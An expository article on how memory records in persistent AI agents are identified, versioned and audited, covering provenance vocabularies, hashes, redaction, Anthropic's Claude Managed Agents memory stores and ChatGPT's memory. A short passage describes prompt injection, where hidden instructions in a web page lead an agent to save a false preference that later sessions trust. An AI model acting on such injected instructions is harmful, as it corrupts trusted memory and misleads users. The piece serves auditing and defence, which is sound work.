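# Identity and auditability of memory records in persistent AI agents

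## What a memory record is, and what "the same record" can mean

A persistent AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that keeps information from one piece of work and uses it in later ones. For example, a coding assistant can follow a repository's conventions for weeks, and a customer-support agent can carry a case through many conversations with several human operators. The model itself retains nothing between runs unless someone retrains it, so ordinary software provides continuity by storing text and feeding it back to the model. A memory record is one stored item, such as a note, a fact, a file or a summary. A session is one continuous run of the agent, with its own transcript.

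Records change between writing and reading. Users correct them, programs merge them, and models rewrite them as summaries, so a later session may read something that no earlier session wrote. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of persistent agents, describes how this can lead to a remembered preference setting the defaults of a software command without anyone noticing, or to a summary from months ago overriding fresh evidence because the search step ranks it higher. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) separates memory from ordinary program state by defining it as persistent state that has consequences for an agent's future decisions and commitments. Foster says an agent that acts on memory has to weigh where it came from.

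### How a memory gets from one session to another

The cycle starts with a session that produces text: the user's messages, the model's replies, the documents it opened and the output of the tools it called. In some designs, the working model chooses what to keep by calling a "save" command during the conversation. In others, a separate program gives the finished transcript to a model and prompts it to list lasting facts. The result goes into a store, which may be a folder of text files, a database or a graph of linked facts. The store usually adds a date and an identifier, a label that stays fixed when the record's content changes. In a later session, software searches the store, selects a few records and places their text in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once.

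A user's message, the memory record made from it, and the text the model later reads can all differ. Suppose a freelance designer tells an agent that the accounts office at Halden, a client, phoned to ask for bills in euros from March because its system keeps rejecting the dollar ones. The transcript contains that message. The memory record might say only "Client wants invoices in euros", omitting the client's name, the starting month and the reason. Weeks later, the retrieval software might condense several records to save space, so the model sees a line such as "Billing: euros, 30 days". An investigator who finds the record in the store may therefore still be wrong about what the model read.

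The designer's message is the record's source evidence, meaning the original message, document or tool output from which the record was made. Making a record from its source, usually with a language model, is a derivation. Records can also be derived from other records, most commonly through consolidation, which rewrites many records into fewer. Some services do this in the background between sessions. Ding and colleagues point out that consolidation can drop the exact date or account detail that a later action needs, even when the resulting summary still does well on tests of recall. Content from a record that a user deleted can also remain in something derived from it.

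The same survey divides the full cycle into ten stages: observing, writing, validating, organizing, retrieving, acting, updating, forgetting, auditing and rolling back. Across the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, research concentrates on accumulating and retrieving state, and much less on governing, repairing or discarding it. They do not present the corpus as a complete count of the field, so the imbalance is approximate. It still helps explain why memory systems can be good at finding a relevant record but poor at establishing which record it is.

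### Two senses of "same", and five tests

Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "same". Numerical identity is being one and the same thing, and qualitative identity is being exactly alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) gives the example of a pan that is cold at one time and hot at another, which is still the same pan but is not exactly alike at both times. Two fresh printouts of a letter are exactly alike, but they are two separate things. The encyclopedia's general article, *Identity*, treats qualitative identity as a matter of degree, so two poodles have more of it than a poodle and a Great Dane. The strict definition is more convenient for stored text, because two strings either match character for character or do not.

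Whether two things can be told apart depends on what information is available about them. The general article considers a theory in which people with equal incomes are indistinguishable. In that theory, "has the same income as" behaves just like "is identical to", but in a richer theory it does not. Similarly, two notes with the same wording are indistinguishable in a store that keeps only text, and a cleanup program will delete one of them. If the store also keeps an identifier and a date for each note, they count as two separate notes.

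The philosopher David Lewis held that supposed problems about identity are really problems about something else, and that one can restate them without the word. For memory records this is good practical advice. "Is it the same record?" breaks up into at least five questions that someone can check separately. Take two stored states, from the same time or from different times:

- Same text: their characters match exactly.
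- Same identifier: the store files both under one label.
- Unbroken version history: a log contains every change that leads from one to the other. A version is the stored state of a record after one particular change.
- Same claim: the two are true in exactly the same circumstances.
- Same source evidence: both go back to the same original messages, documents or tool outputs.

### The invoice note, session by session

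In session 1, the designer's agent writes the note "Client wants invocies in euros", copying the misspelling from the designer's message. The store files it as M1. In session 4, the designer spots the typo and the agent fixes it. By session 9, the store also holds a note M2, "Client pays within 30 days". A consolidation program combines the two into "Client wants invoices in euros and pays within 30 days", saves the result under M1, closes M2 and logs both notes as inputs. In session 12, the designer pastes in a new email in which Halden repeats its request about currency. The extraction step does not check the store for earlier notes, and writes "Client wants invoices in euros" as a new record, M3.

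| States compared | Text | Identifier | Version history | Claim | Source evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice note, session 1 and session 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invoice note of session 4 and merged note | No | Yes | Yes | In part | In part |
| Payment note and merged note | No | No | Yes | In part | In part |
| Invoice note of session 4 and new note of session 12 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

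No two rows of the table have the same results. After the typo fix, the record still passes every test except the strictest. The session 12 note has the same words and makes the same claim as the earlier note, but is not otherwise connected to it.

The identifier test gives an arbitrary answer for the merge. Each note supplied half of the new sentence, but by this test the merged record is the same record as the invoice note, and not the payment note, only because the program saved its output under M1. If the program had saved the output under M2, the merged record would be the same record as the payment note instead.

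Records with identical wording can also differ in the evidence behind them. M3's wording comes from a new email in session 12, so it independently confirms what the designer reported in session 1. If the extraction program had instead run again over the old transcript, it could have produced the same sentence without adding any evidence. Only the source-evidence test distinguishes the two cases. Identical wording can also express different claims. If the designer has two clients, "Client wants invoices in euros" can be true of one and false of the other.

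After session 12, the store also has a practical problem because it holds the euro request twice, once in the merged note and once in M3. If Halden switches back to dollars and the agent corrects M1, M3 will still specify euros, and a later search may return either record. A program that checks the current records for duplicate text will not catch this, because the sentence M3 repeats stopped being a current record in session 9.

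### Why merging and splitting rule out a one-to-one answer

Numerical identity is an equivalence relation, so two things that are each identical to a third are identical to each other. Suppose someone says the invoice note is identical to the merged note because its content went into the merged note, and says the same of the payment note for the same reason. Then the invoice note is the payment note, which is false, because the two were in the store at the same time with different texts. At most one of them can be the merged note, and their contributions to it give no reason to prefer either.

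Splitting a record leads to the same contradiction. If a program cuts the merged note in two, both pieces are equally good candidates for being the same record as the merged note, yet they are two different records. Copying a whole store creates this problem for every record at once. A snapshot, which is a copy of the store at one moment, contains its own M1. Once someone starts a second agent from the snapshot, the two records with that identifier can change independently. Foster raises the question of which of two copies of an agent is the original.

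The Ship of Theseus raises the same difficulty. Workers replace a ship's planks one at a time and build a second ship out of the old planks, so one ship has the continuous history and the other has the original material. One response is to ask "the same *what*?" The renovated ship is then the same ship, and the rebuilt one is the same collection of planks. This works tolerably for the invoice note in session 12, where M1 is the same entry in the store and M3 is the same sentence, because the candidates qualify on different grounds. *Identity Over Time*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that this response doesn't help with an amoeba that divides evenly. It doesn't help with an even merge either. A store can keep the lineage of a record, the graph of versions and derivations that leads to it, and show that the merged note has two parents without having to choose one of them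 as the same record.

The claim test can fail when a model applies it by judging whether two sentences mean roughly the same thing, because small differences can add up over a series of rewrites. *Identity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a series of possible bicycles in which each differs slightly from the one before and the last shares no parts with the first. A note can drift in the same way, from "wants invoices in euros" to "prefers euro billing", to "prefers billing in its own currency", to "prefers local currency where possible". A checker that compares each rewrite only with the previous one may pass every step. It has to compare the last rewrite with the original message to measure how far the note has drifted.

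### A vocabulary for lineage: W3C PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a general vocabulary, PROV, for describing a thing's provenance, meaning who or what produced it, when, and from which sources. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is whatever bears responsibility, whether a person, an organization or running software. An AI agent counts as running software, and PROV's delegation relation can record that it acts on a user's behalf.

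The phrase "fixed aspects" settles how PROV handles change. A car in Boston and the same car after the drive to Cambridge may be two entities, because each has its location fixed. Likewise each version of the invoice note can be an entity with an identifier of its own, and relations do the rest. Derivation connects an entity to one from which it was transformed, updated or constructed. Revision is a derivation whose result keeps substantial content from the original. Specialization connects an entity to a more general one, as the BBC news home page of 23 March 2012 is a specialization of the BBC news home page. In a slightly simplified form of PROV's notation, the invoice example comes out as follows:

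```
specializationOf(M1-v1, M1)
specializationOf(M1-v2, M1)
specializationOf(M1-v3, M1)
wasDerivedFrom(M1-v2, M1-v1, [type = Revision])
wasDerivedFrom(M1-v3, M1-v2)
wasDerivedFrom(M1-v3, M2-v1)
wasDerivedFrom(M3-v1, halden-email)
```

We don't need to decide which note the merged one "really" is. M3 has a separate line of descent, even though its wording is familiar. In a closely parallel example from the specification, one program computes 4 as the length of the string "abcd" and another computes 4 as the sum of 3 and 1. The results are two entities with the same value.

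Moreau and Missier stress that, in PROV, using something is not enough for derivation. If a painter mixes a color that never reaches the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint. The source must have influenced the result, but PROV does not specify how to establish this, which is difficult when a language model produces the result. If a consolidation program gives a model forty notes and gets back five lines, its log can show that the model received all forty, but that does not establish which of them shaped the third line.

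*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works that draws on PROV, also distinguishes what influenced an output from what supports it. A false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing, so a complete and accurate graph of influences can still lead back to a record that nobody should have believed. The survey also found few reports of traces protected against tampering, so in much of this work the graph is only as reliable as whoever keeps it.

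### Identity and integrity in archives

Archivists faced a version of this problem when offices moved from paper to computers. *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002), from the InterPARES research project on preserving such records, divides authenticity into identity and integrity. Identity here means the attributes that distinguish a record from all others, including the names of its author, writer and addressee, the dates it was made, sent and received, its subject, any attachments, and its link to other records of the same activity. This is closer to a full account of where the record belongs, and differs from both numerical and qualitative identity. Integrity means that the record is complete and uncorrupted in all essential respects. *Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* restates identity and integrity as two questions: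 did the person who purports to have written the record write it, and has it since changed in a way that affects its essential character?

A record can keep its integrity in this sense even if its bits change. An email can survive as plain text if it still has its author, addressee, receivers, date and content, whereas a map must keep its colors. InterPARES holds that virtually all electronic records have changed in some way, because storing and retrieving them moves them between systems. By this standard, the typo fix in session 4 preserves the record's integrity. The merge in session 9 differs because payment terms were not part of what the invoice note was meant to communicate. An archivist would more naturally treat the result as a new record with links to two older ones.

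The agent's note, "Client wants invoices in euros", was weak on identity from the start. It gave no author, addressee or date, and nobody could tell which client it concerned without separate information about its origin. InterPARES also requires a procedure for identifying the authoritative copy when several copies of a record exist. Although the merged note and M3 are not copies of each other, an agent that finds both needs a similar rule once they disagree.

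### Content hashes and digital signatures

A content hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a record's exact bytes. SHA-256, a widely used formula, always produces 64 hexadecimal characters, however long the record is. The same bytes always give the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make two different records with the same hash. The corrected note of session 4 and the new note of session 12 share a hash if the program hashes only the text, but not if it also includes the identifier and the date. A hash can't reveal a change if the person who alters the record can also replace the stored hash. Merkle logs make this weakness harder to exploit by combining the hashes of many entries into one.

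A valid digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed the record's exact bytes. The signer combines the record's hash with the private key, which nobody else should have, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. The signature does not show that the record's content is true or that the model extracted it faithfully, and anyone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures.

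Hash and signature checks are stricter than an archivist's judgment, but they don't distinguish minor changes from important ones. Correcting "invocies" to "invoices" makes both checks fail, as does changing "euros" to "dollars", and the size of the mismatch doesn't indicate which change was made. Finding out requires comparing the versions, which is possible only if the store kept them.

### What an auditor wants to know

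Suppose the agent sends Halden an invoice in euros in session 6, and Halden disputes it months later, after the merge. An auditor wants to know which record the model recalled when it prepared the invoice, which version of that record it was, who wrote that version and from what source, and whether anyone has altered it since.

An auditor cannot rely on the store's current contents to determine what the model recalled. M1 held the corrected sentence in session 6 but now holds the merged one, so an auditor who follows only the identifier finds the wrong text. The audit trail, a chronological log of who created, changed, read or deleted records, must therefore include reads and give each record's version as well as its identifier. If the retrieval software condenses records before the model sees them, the log must also include the condensed text.

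"Who wrote it" may have several answers for one record: the working model in session 1, the same model on the designer's instruction in session 4, and a consolidation program in session 9. Answering "from what" requires a pointer to the source evidence, which is useful only as long as someone keeps the transcript. To check for later alteration, the auditor needs a hash or signature made when the record was written and stored where whoever can edit the record cannot change it. With this information, the auditor can trace the version that session 6 used back through one typo to the designer's message about a phone call, but not to anything Halden wrote. The only statement from Halden itself is the email behind M3, which reached the agent six sessions after the invoice went out.

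## Claude Managed Agents: files with identifiers and version histories

Claude Managed Agents is an Anthropic service on which other companies run agents. It stores memory records as text files, saves a new version at every change and keeps a transcript of each session. An auditor investigating a case like Halden's disputed invoice could therefore look up most of the answers. Anthropic promised in its April 2026 launch announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, that developers could tell which agent and session a memory came from. That holds as long as the version and the session both still exist. Finding the message in the session that led to a particular sentence in the memory takes manual work.

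### Files in a shared folder

To carry information from one session to the next, a developer creates a memory store, a named collection of text documents, and attaches it when starting a session. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that the agent sees the store as a folder. For example, a store called "Client Notes" appears at `/mnt/memory/client-notes/`. The agent reads and writes its files with the same tools it uses for any other file. Developers can also edit the files from their own programs through the API, or by hand in the Console, the service's web dashboard.

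Each file is one memory record and has three labels. Its identifier begins with `mem_`. Its path gives its place in the folder, such as `/clients/halden.md`. Its content hash is the SHA-256 fingerprint of its text.

A file can hold up to 100 kB of text, enough for hundreds of separate facts. If the designer's agent keeps Halden's currency, payment terms and postal address in one file, all three share an identifier and a version history, so correcting the address also creates a new version of the payment terms. Anthropic has advised developers to use many small files, which would bring each record closer to a single claim, but the agent usually decides which facts go in which file.

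### What each version contains

Anthropic's *List Memory Versions* lists 13 fields for each version. They include the version's own identifier, the file's identifier, its path, its hash, its complete text at that point, the time, the kind of change and the actor (whoever made the change). The kind of change is "created", "modified" or "deleted". A "deleted" version is a tombstone, a log entry that records a deletion but omits the deleted content. It still shows the file's path, and the text remains in the previous version for as long as the service retains that version.

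Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists four kinds of actor:

- a session, when an agent wrote the file while working
- an API key, the credential of a program that called the API directly
- a user, when a person made the change, for instance in the Console
- a service account, which an automated program uses to log in under its own name

The service records the actor at the time of the change and never updates it, so an old version may contain the identifier of a session or user that no longer exists. The actor field can also be empty.

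The table follows one file through a series of changes. Letters stand for different texts, and the file has the same identifier throughout.

| Action | Version added | Path | Actor | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent writes the file in session 1 | created | /halden.md | session 1 | A |
| Agent corrects a typo in session 4 | modified | /halden.md | session 4 | B |
| A program saves the same text again | none | /halden.md | none | B |
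| The designer moves the file in the Console | modified | /clients/halden.md | user | B |
| A program adds payment terms | modified | /clients/halden.md | API key | C |
| A program restores the text of session 4 | modified | /clients/halden.md | API key | B |
| The designer deletes the file | deleted | /clients/halden.md | user | none |

A rename is an ordinary update, and Anthropic's *Update a Memory* states that a record keeps its identifier when its path changes. Anthropic does not specify whether this also holds when an agent moves a file with a shell command inside the folder.

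There is no restore command. To roll back, someone retrieves an old version and writes its text into the file again, which adds a new version at the top of the history. The replaced version stays in the history, so an auditor can still find out what the agent would have read before the rollback. But the service marks a rollback "modified", like any other edit, so to recognize one the auditor has to notice that its hash matches an earlier version's.

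### Deleting a file and creating it again

Suppose the designer regrets the deletion, and a program creates a new file at `/clients/halden.md` with the old text. Anthropic does not state whether this file gets a new identifier. It defines "created" as the first version in any record's lineage, and reusing the old identifier would contradict that by putting a second "created" entry partway through the record's history. Anthropic's software documentation from May 2026 calls the path "the create key", which could suggest that the path determines the record, but the more natural reading is that a program supplies a path when it creates a file and uses the identifier from then on. A new identifier is therefore likely, and a developer could check in a minute by trying it.

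If the recreated file has a new identifier, it passes the same-text test from the invoice example but fails the identifier and version-history tests. None of the 13 fields links the new record to the old one. An auditor who lists the new file's versions would see only those since its recreation. To find the earlier ones, the auditor would have to list every version in the store and pick out those with the same path. This also affects ordinary recoveries, because Anthropic recommends rolling back a deleted record by creating the file again.

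### Checking the hash before an edit

Several sessions can share a store, so two writers may work on the same file at once. If a program reads the Halden file to add a phone number, and an agent changes the currency before the program saves, the program's save would restore the old currency. To prevent this, the program can send the hash of the text it read. The service applies the edit only if the file's current hash matches. Otherwise it returns an error, and the program rereads the file and retries. Anthropic's *Memories* describes a similar check for deletions and one exception for updates, which succeed with any hash if the file already has exactly the requested text and path.

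The hash check tests only whether the text is the same, so it can miss intervening edits. If someone changes the file and someone else restores it, the history has two more versions, but the hash returns to its old value and the check passes. This is good enough for preventing lost edits. A program that needs to detect any intervening change can compare the identifier of the file's current version, which the service returns with the file.

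The check is also optional. Anthropic promised at launch that agents could work on one store at the same time without overwriting each other, but it documents the hash check only for API requests and does not explain what happens when two agents save the same file through their folders. If one save does overwrite another, the earlier text is still kept as a version.

### Tracing a wrong preference

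The designer has another client, Marlow, with a file at `/clients/marlow.md`. In session 14 the designer mentions that Marlow's draft contract can stay in Word, and pastes in an email in which Halden asks for its invoices as Word files. The agent adds a line to Marlow's file: "Send invoices as Word files." In session 17 it adds Marlow's new address to the same file. In session 20 it reads the file and sends Marlow an invoice in Word, which Marlow's accounting system can't open.

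An auditor starts with session 20. Anthropic's *Session event stream* shows how to list a session's past events and filter them down to tool calls and their results. The result of the call that opened Marlow's file contains the text the model received and a timestamp. The call and its result are recorded as they would be for any other file, so the auditor should expect a path and some text, but no version label.

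To find which version the agent read, the auditor looks up the file's identifier and lists its history. The latest version from before the read is the obvious candidate. To confirm it, the auditor can hash the text in the tool result and compare that with the version's hash. This works only if the tool returned the whole file with nothing added. If it returned an excerpt or added line numbers, the auditor has to compare the wording directly. If a rollback has given two versions the same text, their hashes are identical, so the auditor also needs the times.

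The candidate version lists session 17 as its actor, but session 17 only added an address. The actor is whoever made the latest change to the file, and the bad line was already there. The auditor therefore works backward, comparing each version with the one before it, and finds that session 14 wrote the version that introduced the line.

The last step is to open the transcript of session 14. The session viewer described in Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* shows the changes a session made to its memory stores, along with the conversation, the tool calls and the model's thinking. The auditor finds the write and reads backward. The line came either from the remark about Marlow's contract, which the agent stretched to cover invoices, or from Halden's email, which the agent filed under the wrong client. These faults have different remedies, and the auditor can't tell them apart from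 the version history. The model's thinking may mention one of the two sources, which is useful evidence but doesn't prove what led to the line.

A developer could make this last step easier by telling the agent to quote the message behind each preference. The developer can include up to 4,096 characters of instructions on how to use a store when attaching it. The model would choose the quotation, so the auditor would still have to check it against the transcript, but would know where to look.

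### Where the trail breaks

Deleting session 14 would remove the service's only copy of the conversation behind the line. Anthropic's *Session operations* warns that deletion permanently removes the session's record and events but leaves memory stores unchanged. The line would stay in Marlow's file, and its version would carry the identifier of a session that nobody can open. Deleting session 20 would remove the evidence that the agent read the file, since the version history records changes, not reads. A developer can close a session without this loss by archiving it, which blocks new events and preserves the old ones.

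The service keeps each version for at least 30 days after it was written, then may delete it. It keeps recent versions of a live file for longer, though Anthropic gives no number for "recent". A file that rarely changes may therefore have a history going back many months, while one that changes every day may lose the version in which a line first appeared, even though agents are still reading that line. If the version of Marlow's file from session 14 had been deleted, the oldest surviving version might be from session 17, and an auditor could wrongly trace the line to that session. An auditor can tell that earlier versions are missing if the oldest entry in the history is "modified" instead of "created".

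The exception for recent versions covers only live files. If someone deletes a file that nobody has edited for six months, the version holding its text is older than 30 days and no longer belongs to a live file, so under Anthropic's stated terms the service may discard it immediately. The June 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Using agent memory* said the audit trail "stays complete" after a deletion. Anthropic has since changed this to say that the trail covers deleted records subject to the retention rules, and it advises developers who need a longer history to export the versions. According to Anthropic's *Memory Stores*, deleting a whole store immediately makes all its records and versions irretrievable.

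Even with every version in place, a version whose actor is a session doesn't include the user or API key that started that session. Anthropic points out that the actor field therefore shows who made the write, not who is ultimately responsible, so an auditor has to look up the session separately. The field also doesn't show what prompted the write. The June copy of the guide warns about prompt injection, in which a web page or document contains hidden instructions that the model follows. An agent following such instructions could save a false preference, which later sessions would read as trusted memory. The version would list a session as its actor, just as it would for a legitimate note. Attaching a store as read-only prevents this, but the agent then can't save anything there.

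Timing is a less reliable guide to which version the agent read when a company runs the agent's working environment on its own machines. The agent then works on a downloaded copy of the store, which a separate program syncs with the original. A read may therefore have returned slightly older text than the version history shows for that minute, so the hash is the better guide.

Customers and agents can redact a version but can't otherwise edit it. But Anthropic's service stores both the texts and the hashes, and the 13 fields include no digital signature. An outside auditor therefore has to trust Anthropic's copy or compare it with an earlier export.

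### Redaction

Sometimes a version history contains something that must be removed, such as a password that an agent saved by mistake. Redaction blanks a version's text, path, size and hash. The entry stays in the list with its identifier, the time, the kind of change and the original actor, and the service adds who redacted it and when. An auditor can then see that session 8 changed the file on a certain date and that a particular user later removed the content, without learning what it was. Agents can't redact versions, so an agent that wrote something bad can't remove it from the history.

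Blanking the hash makes sense because a hash can reveal the hidden content. If the content were a phone number, someone could hash every possible phone number and see which one matched. But without the hash, an auditor who holds an old copy of the text can no longer use the service to confirm that it is what the version contained.

Developers cannot redact the current version of a live file. They must first write a clean version or delete the file, and then redact the old version. Every version contains the file's complete text, so if a password stayed in the file through five edits, the developer must redact each version that includes it. The "deleted" entry, or tombstone, keeps the file's path, so if the path is sensitive, as in `/patients/jane-doe.md`, the developer must redact that entry too.

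Redacting a version also does not change the transcripts. The tool call that saved the password contains it, and so does the result of every later read. Removing these copies requires deleting the sessions, which also deletes the source evidence for everything else the agent saved during them.

### Dreams

Agents save notes piecemeal, so after many sessions a store accumulates duplicates and contradictions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a form of consolidation called dreaming, a name OpenAI also uses for a process in ChatGPT. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a developer selects one memory store, 1 to 100 past sessions and a model, and can add instructions on what to focus on. The service copies the store, and the model works through the copy and the session transcripts, merging duplicates, replacing outdated entries with the latest value and adding new insights.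 This takes from minutes to a few hours and produces an ordinary memory store, which the developer can review, attach to later sessions or discard. If the job fails or is canceled, the unfinished store remains, so an auditor should check the job's status before relying on its output.

By default, a dream leaves the input store unchanged, but Anthropic's *Create a Dream* includes an option to write the result into that store. Anthropic's guide states that a dream never modifies the input store, which is now true only of the default setting. An auditor can compare the complete old store with the new one after a default run, but if the result was written into the input store, the replaced text survives only in the version history, subject to the retention rules for versions.

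The service's record of a dream has 14 fields, including the input store, the list of sessions, the instructions, the model and the identifier of the session in which the dream ran. The output field contains only the identifier of a store, with nothing about the files in it, according to Anthropic's API reference of December 2026. Files in the new store have versions with the usual 13 fields. The actor in those versions is presumably the dream's own session, which would let an auditor trace a file to the dream but not to particular inputs. So no field connects an output record to the input records or transcripts it came from. Anthropic also doesn't specify whether the copied files keep their identifiers or their old versions.

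Suppose the designer runs a dream over the client files and 40 sessions, and the new store has a file `/clients/general.md` with the line "Clients want invoices as Word files". The service can show that this came out of one store and 40 transcripts. Anything more exact requires reconstruction:

1. Use the version history to recover the input files as they stood when the dream began, since later sessions may have changed them.
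2. Compare hashes between the two stores. A file with the same path and hash was probably carried over unchanged, and one with the same path and different text was probably edited.
3. For a file with no counterpart, such as `general.md`, open the dream's own transcript and list what the model read before it wrote the file. The service archives this session when the dream ends, so the transcript remains unless someone deletes it.
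4. Read those files and transcripts, and judge which of them support the line.

The third step may not rule out many inputs. A model could read the whole store and all 40 transcripts before writing its first file, which would leave every input as a candidate. The auditor would then face the same problem as in the PROV example of forty notes and five lines.

The fourth step can still uncover a serious error. The line about Word files appears to rest on two independent records, one for Halden and one for Marlow. If the auditor of session 14 concluded that Marlow's preference came from Halden's email and was recorded in the wrong file, the general rule rests on a single request that the dream counted twice. To find this out, the auditor needs the input files, their versions and the transcript of session 14. Anthropic suggests that developers switch to the new store after a dream and then "archive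 or delete the original". Archiving keeps the old files readable, but deleting removes the two client files and their histories, which leaves the auditor with the general rule and a list of 40 sessions to read.

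## ChatGPT's memory: from a list of notes to a continually rewritten summary

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, also has a background process that rewrites its memory, but its users can inspect much less than developers can in Claude Managed Agents. They can read a summary of what the system remembers and, below some answers, a list of sources. OpenAI documents no way to look up what the current system's memory held on an earlier date.

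### Three designs in two years

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the current system, compares it with two earlier designs. Saved memories, launched in April 2024, were a list of short notes. The model wrote them during a conversation when the user gave a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Users could read the list and delete items.

Users initiated few of these notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of chat data from 80 people, found that the participants had initiated 84 of their memories, or 4.1%. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. The list was easy to audit because each note was a separate item that the model had written during a particular conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* traced the memories it studied to 1,058 conversations.

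In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, the first version of what it calls dreaming, that drew on past chats without needing a cue. ChatGPT also kept using the saved list. *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes a prompt that made the model type out the resulting profile, which covered Willison's home town, fondness for pelicans, programming interests and average message length. Some entries gave a range of months, such as June to October 2024, but none of the entries he quotes identified a particular chat.

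The June 2026 system, Dreaming V3, made the background process the main form of memory. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, so the evidence for a memory may be an email that somebody else wrote. Glasp's *Your AI Is Dreaming About You* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not published the architecture in detail. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the memory is a set of separate entries with identifiers or one text that the process rewrites as a whole.

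### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested all three designs on recall, preferences and whether memories were up to date. In a recall test, the user asks a question that depends on a fact about them, such as what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". In a preference test, a vegetarian might ask for meal suggestions. In a test of whether memories are up to date, the right answer depends on how much time has passed, as when someone back from a trip asks for takeout nearby.

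The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's memory scored 41.5% on recall in 2024, 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. Its score on preferences rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026, and razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background* gives the 2025 score as 55.3%. Its score on staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. The latest redesign therefore helped most with staying current, which gained about 23 points, compared with 15 for recall and 16 for preferences.

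These large gains are in the quality of answers. If ChatGPT names the wrong camera, the score doesn't show whether the memory was wrong or the model didn't use it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any test of whether someone can trace a remembered statement to its source.

### The trip to Singapore

OpenAI illustrates currency with a memory that first reads "You're going to Singapore in July" and, once the trip is over, "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The update prevents ChatGPT from recommending restaurants in Singapore to someone who has gone home. Whether the two sentences are the same record depends on the test:

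| Test | Same? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Text | No | The tense has changed and the year is new |
| Identifier | Unknown | OpenAI describes no identifiers for synthesized memories |
| Version history | Unknown | If OpenAI logs the rewrite, it describes no way for users to see the log |
| Claim | No | One reports a plan, the other a completed trip |
| Source evidence | Perhaps | It depends on what led to the rewrite |

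Both sentences are about the same trip, but one can be true when the other is false. Suppose the user mentions the trip in May and cancels it in June without telling ChatGPT. The first sentence was a fair report of the plan when the system wrote it, but the second is false.

The new sentence may or may not rest on new evidence. If the user asked for a dinner recommendation from Singapore in July, that chat is a second source and confirms that the trip took place. But the process may have had only the May chat and the current date. In that case, the old and new sentences both come from the same message, which can't confirm the trip because it was written before July. OpenAI's description, that memories update automatically "as time passes", fits both cases. The new sentence is the same in both, so anyone who needs to know whether the user went has to search the chats.

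### What the memory held in July

An accurate update can also remove information that people need to investigate a mistake. Suppose the designer from the invoice example tells ChatGPT in May about a work trip to Singapore in the second week of July. On 2 July the designer asks for a good time to call Halden the following week. ChatGPT suggests noon in San Francisco, which is 3 a.m. in Singapore, and the designer misses the call.

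In September the designer looks into what went wrong. The memory now contains the sentence "You went to Singapore in July 2026", which is true, but the designer can't tell from it what the memory contained on 2 July. The memory may have included the trip, and the model failed to use it. Or the background process may not yet have picked up the trip from the May chat, or may have recorded the wrong week and corrected it later. The designer needs to know which happened because a fault in the model's reasoning needs a different remedy from a fault in the memory.

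The May chat doesn't settle the matter either, because it records what the designer said, not what the system stored. The designer would need the memory's text as of 2 July. The summary page shows when it was last updated, according to longform.social, but that doesn't date the individual sentences. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), a paper on AI companions, describes the same limitation across agent memory systems. If users can see a memory store at all, they see its contents at one moment, with no indication of what the system discarded.

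A careful user could copy the summary page every week. The copies would work as dated snapshots, though only of what the page displays.

### The memory summary and Sources

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the memory summary does not include everything ChatGPT remembers. It may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A statement's presence in the summary therefore shows that ChatGPT remembers it, but its absence doesn't show that ChatGPT has forgotten it. Users can type a correction into a box on the page or highlight a passage and correct it. They can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but the model composes that reply on request and may leave things out.

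Sources, which OpenAI introduced in May 2026, are closer to an audit trail because they are tied to a particular answer. When personal context has shaped a response, an icon below it may open a list of the past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files or emails that contributed.

An incident from a year earlier shows why this helps. Willison uploaded a photo of a dog, asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume, and got a picture with a "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. When Willison asked why, ChatGPT cited the setting of the photo and earlier mentions of the town. The explanation was plausible, but the model wrote it after the image was made. A list of the chats that contributed to the image would have been better evidence of why the sign appeared.

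OpenAI cautions that Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response. If the May chat is listed under the 2 July answer, the designer can conclude that ChatGPT had found the trip and the model handled it badly. If the chat is missing, the designer learns very little, because it may still have shaped the answer. ChatGPT also omits Sources when a user shares a conversation by link, so an outside auditor who receives the link cannot see them.

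### Deleting a fact

A saved memory and the chat it came from are separate records, and deleting one does not automatically delete the other. OpenAI's instructions for removing a saved fact completely are to delete the memory and the chat where the user first shared it. The user must then also remove the fact from the memory summary, from any other chats, including archived ones, from stored files and from connected apps. Each of the available controls does only part of this:

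| Action | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a saved memory | The memory, though OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days | The chat it came from and mentions in other chats |
| Delete a chat | The chat | A saved memory made from it |
| Select "Don't mention this again" | Nothing; it reduces future references | The original chat, file or email |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | What ChatGPT remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
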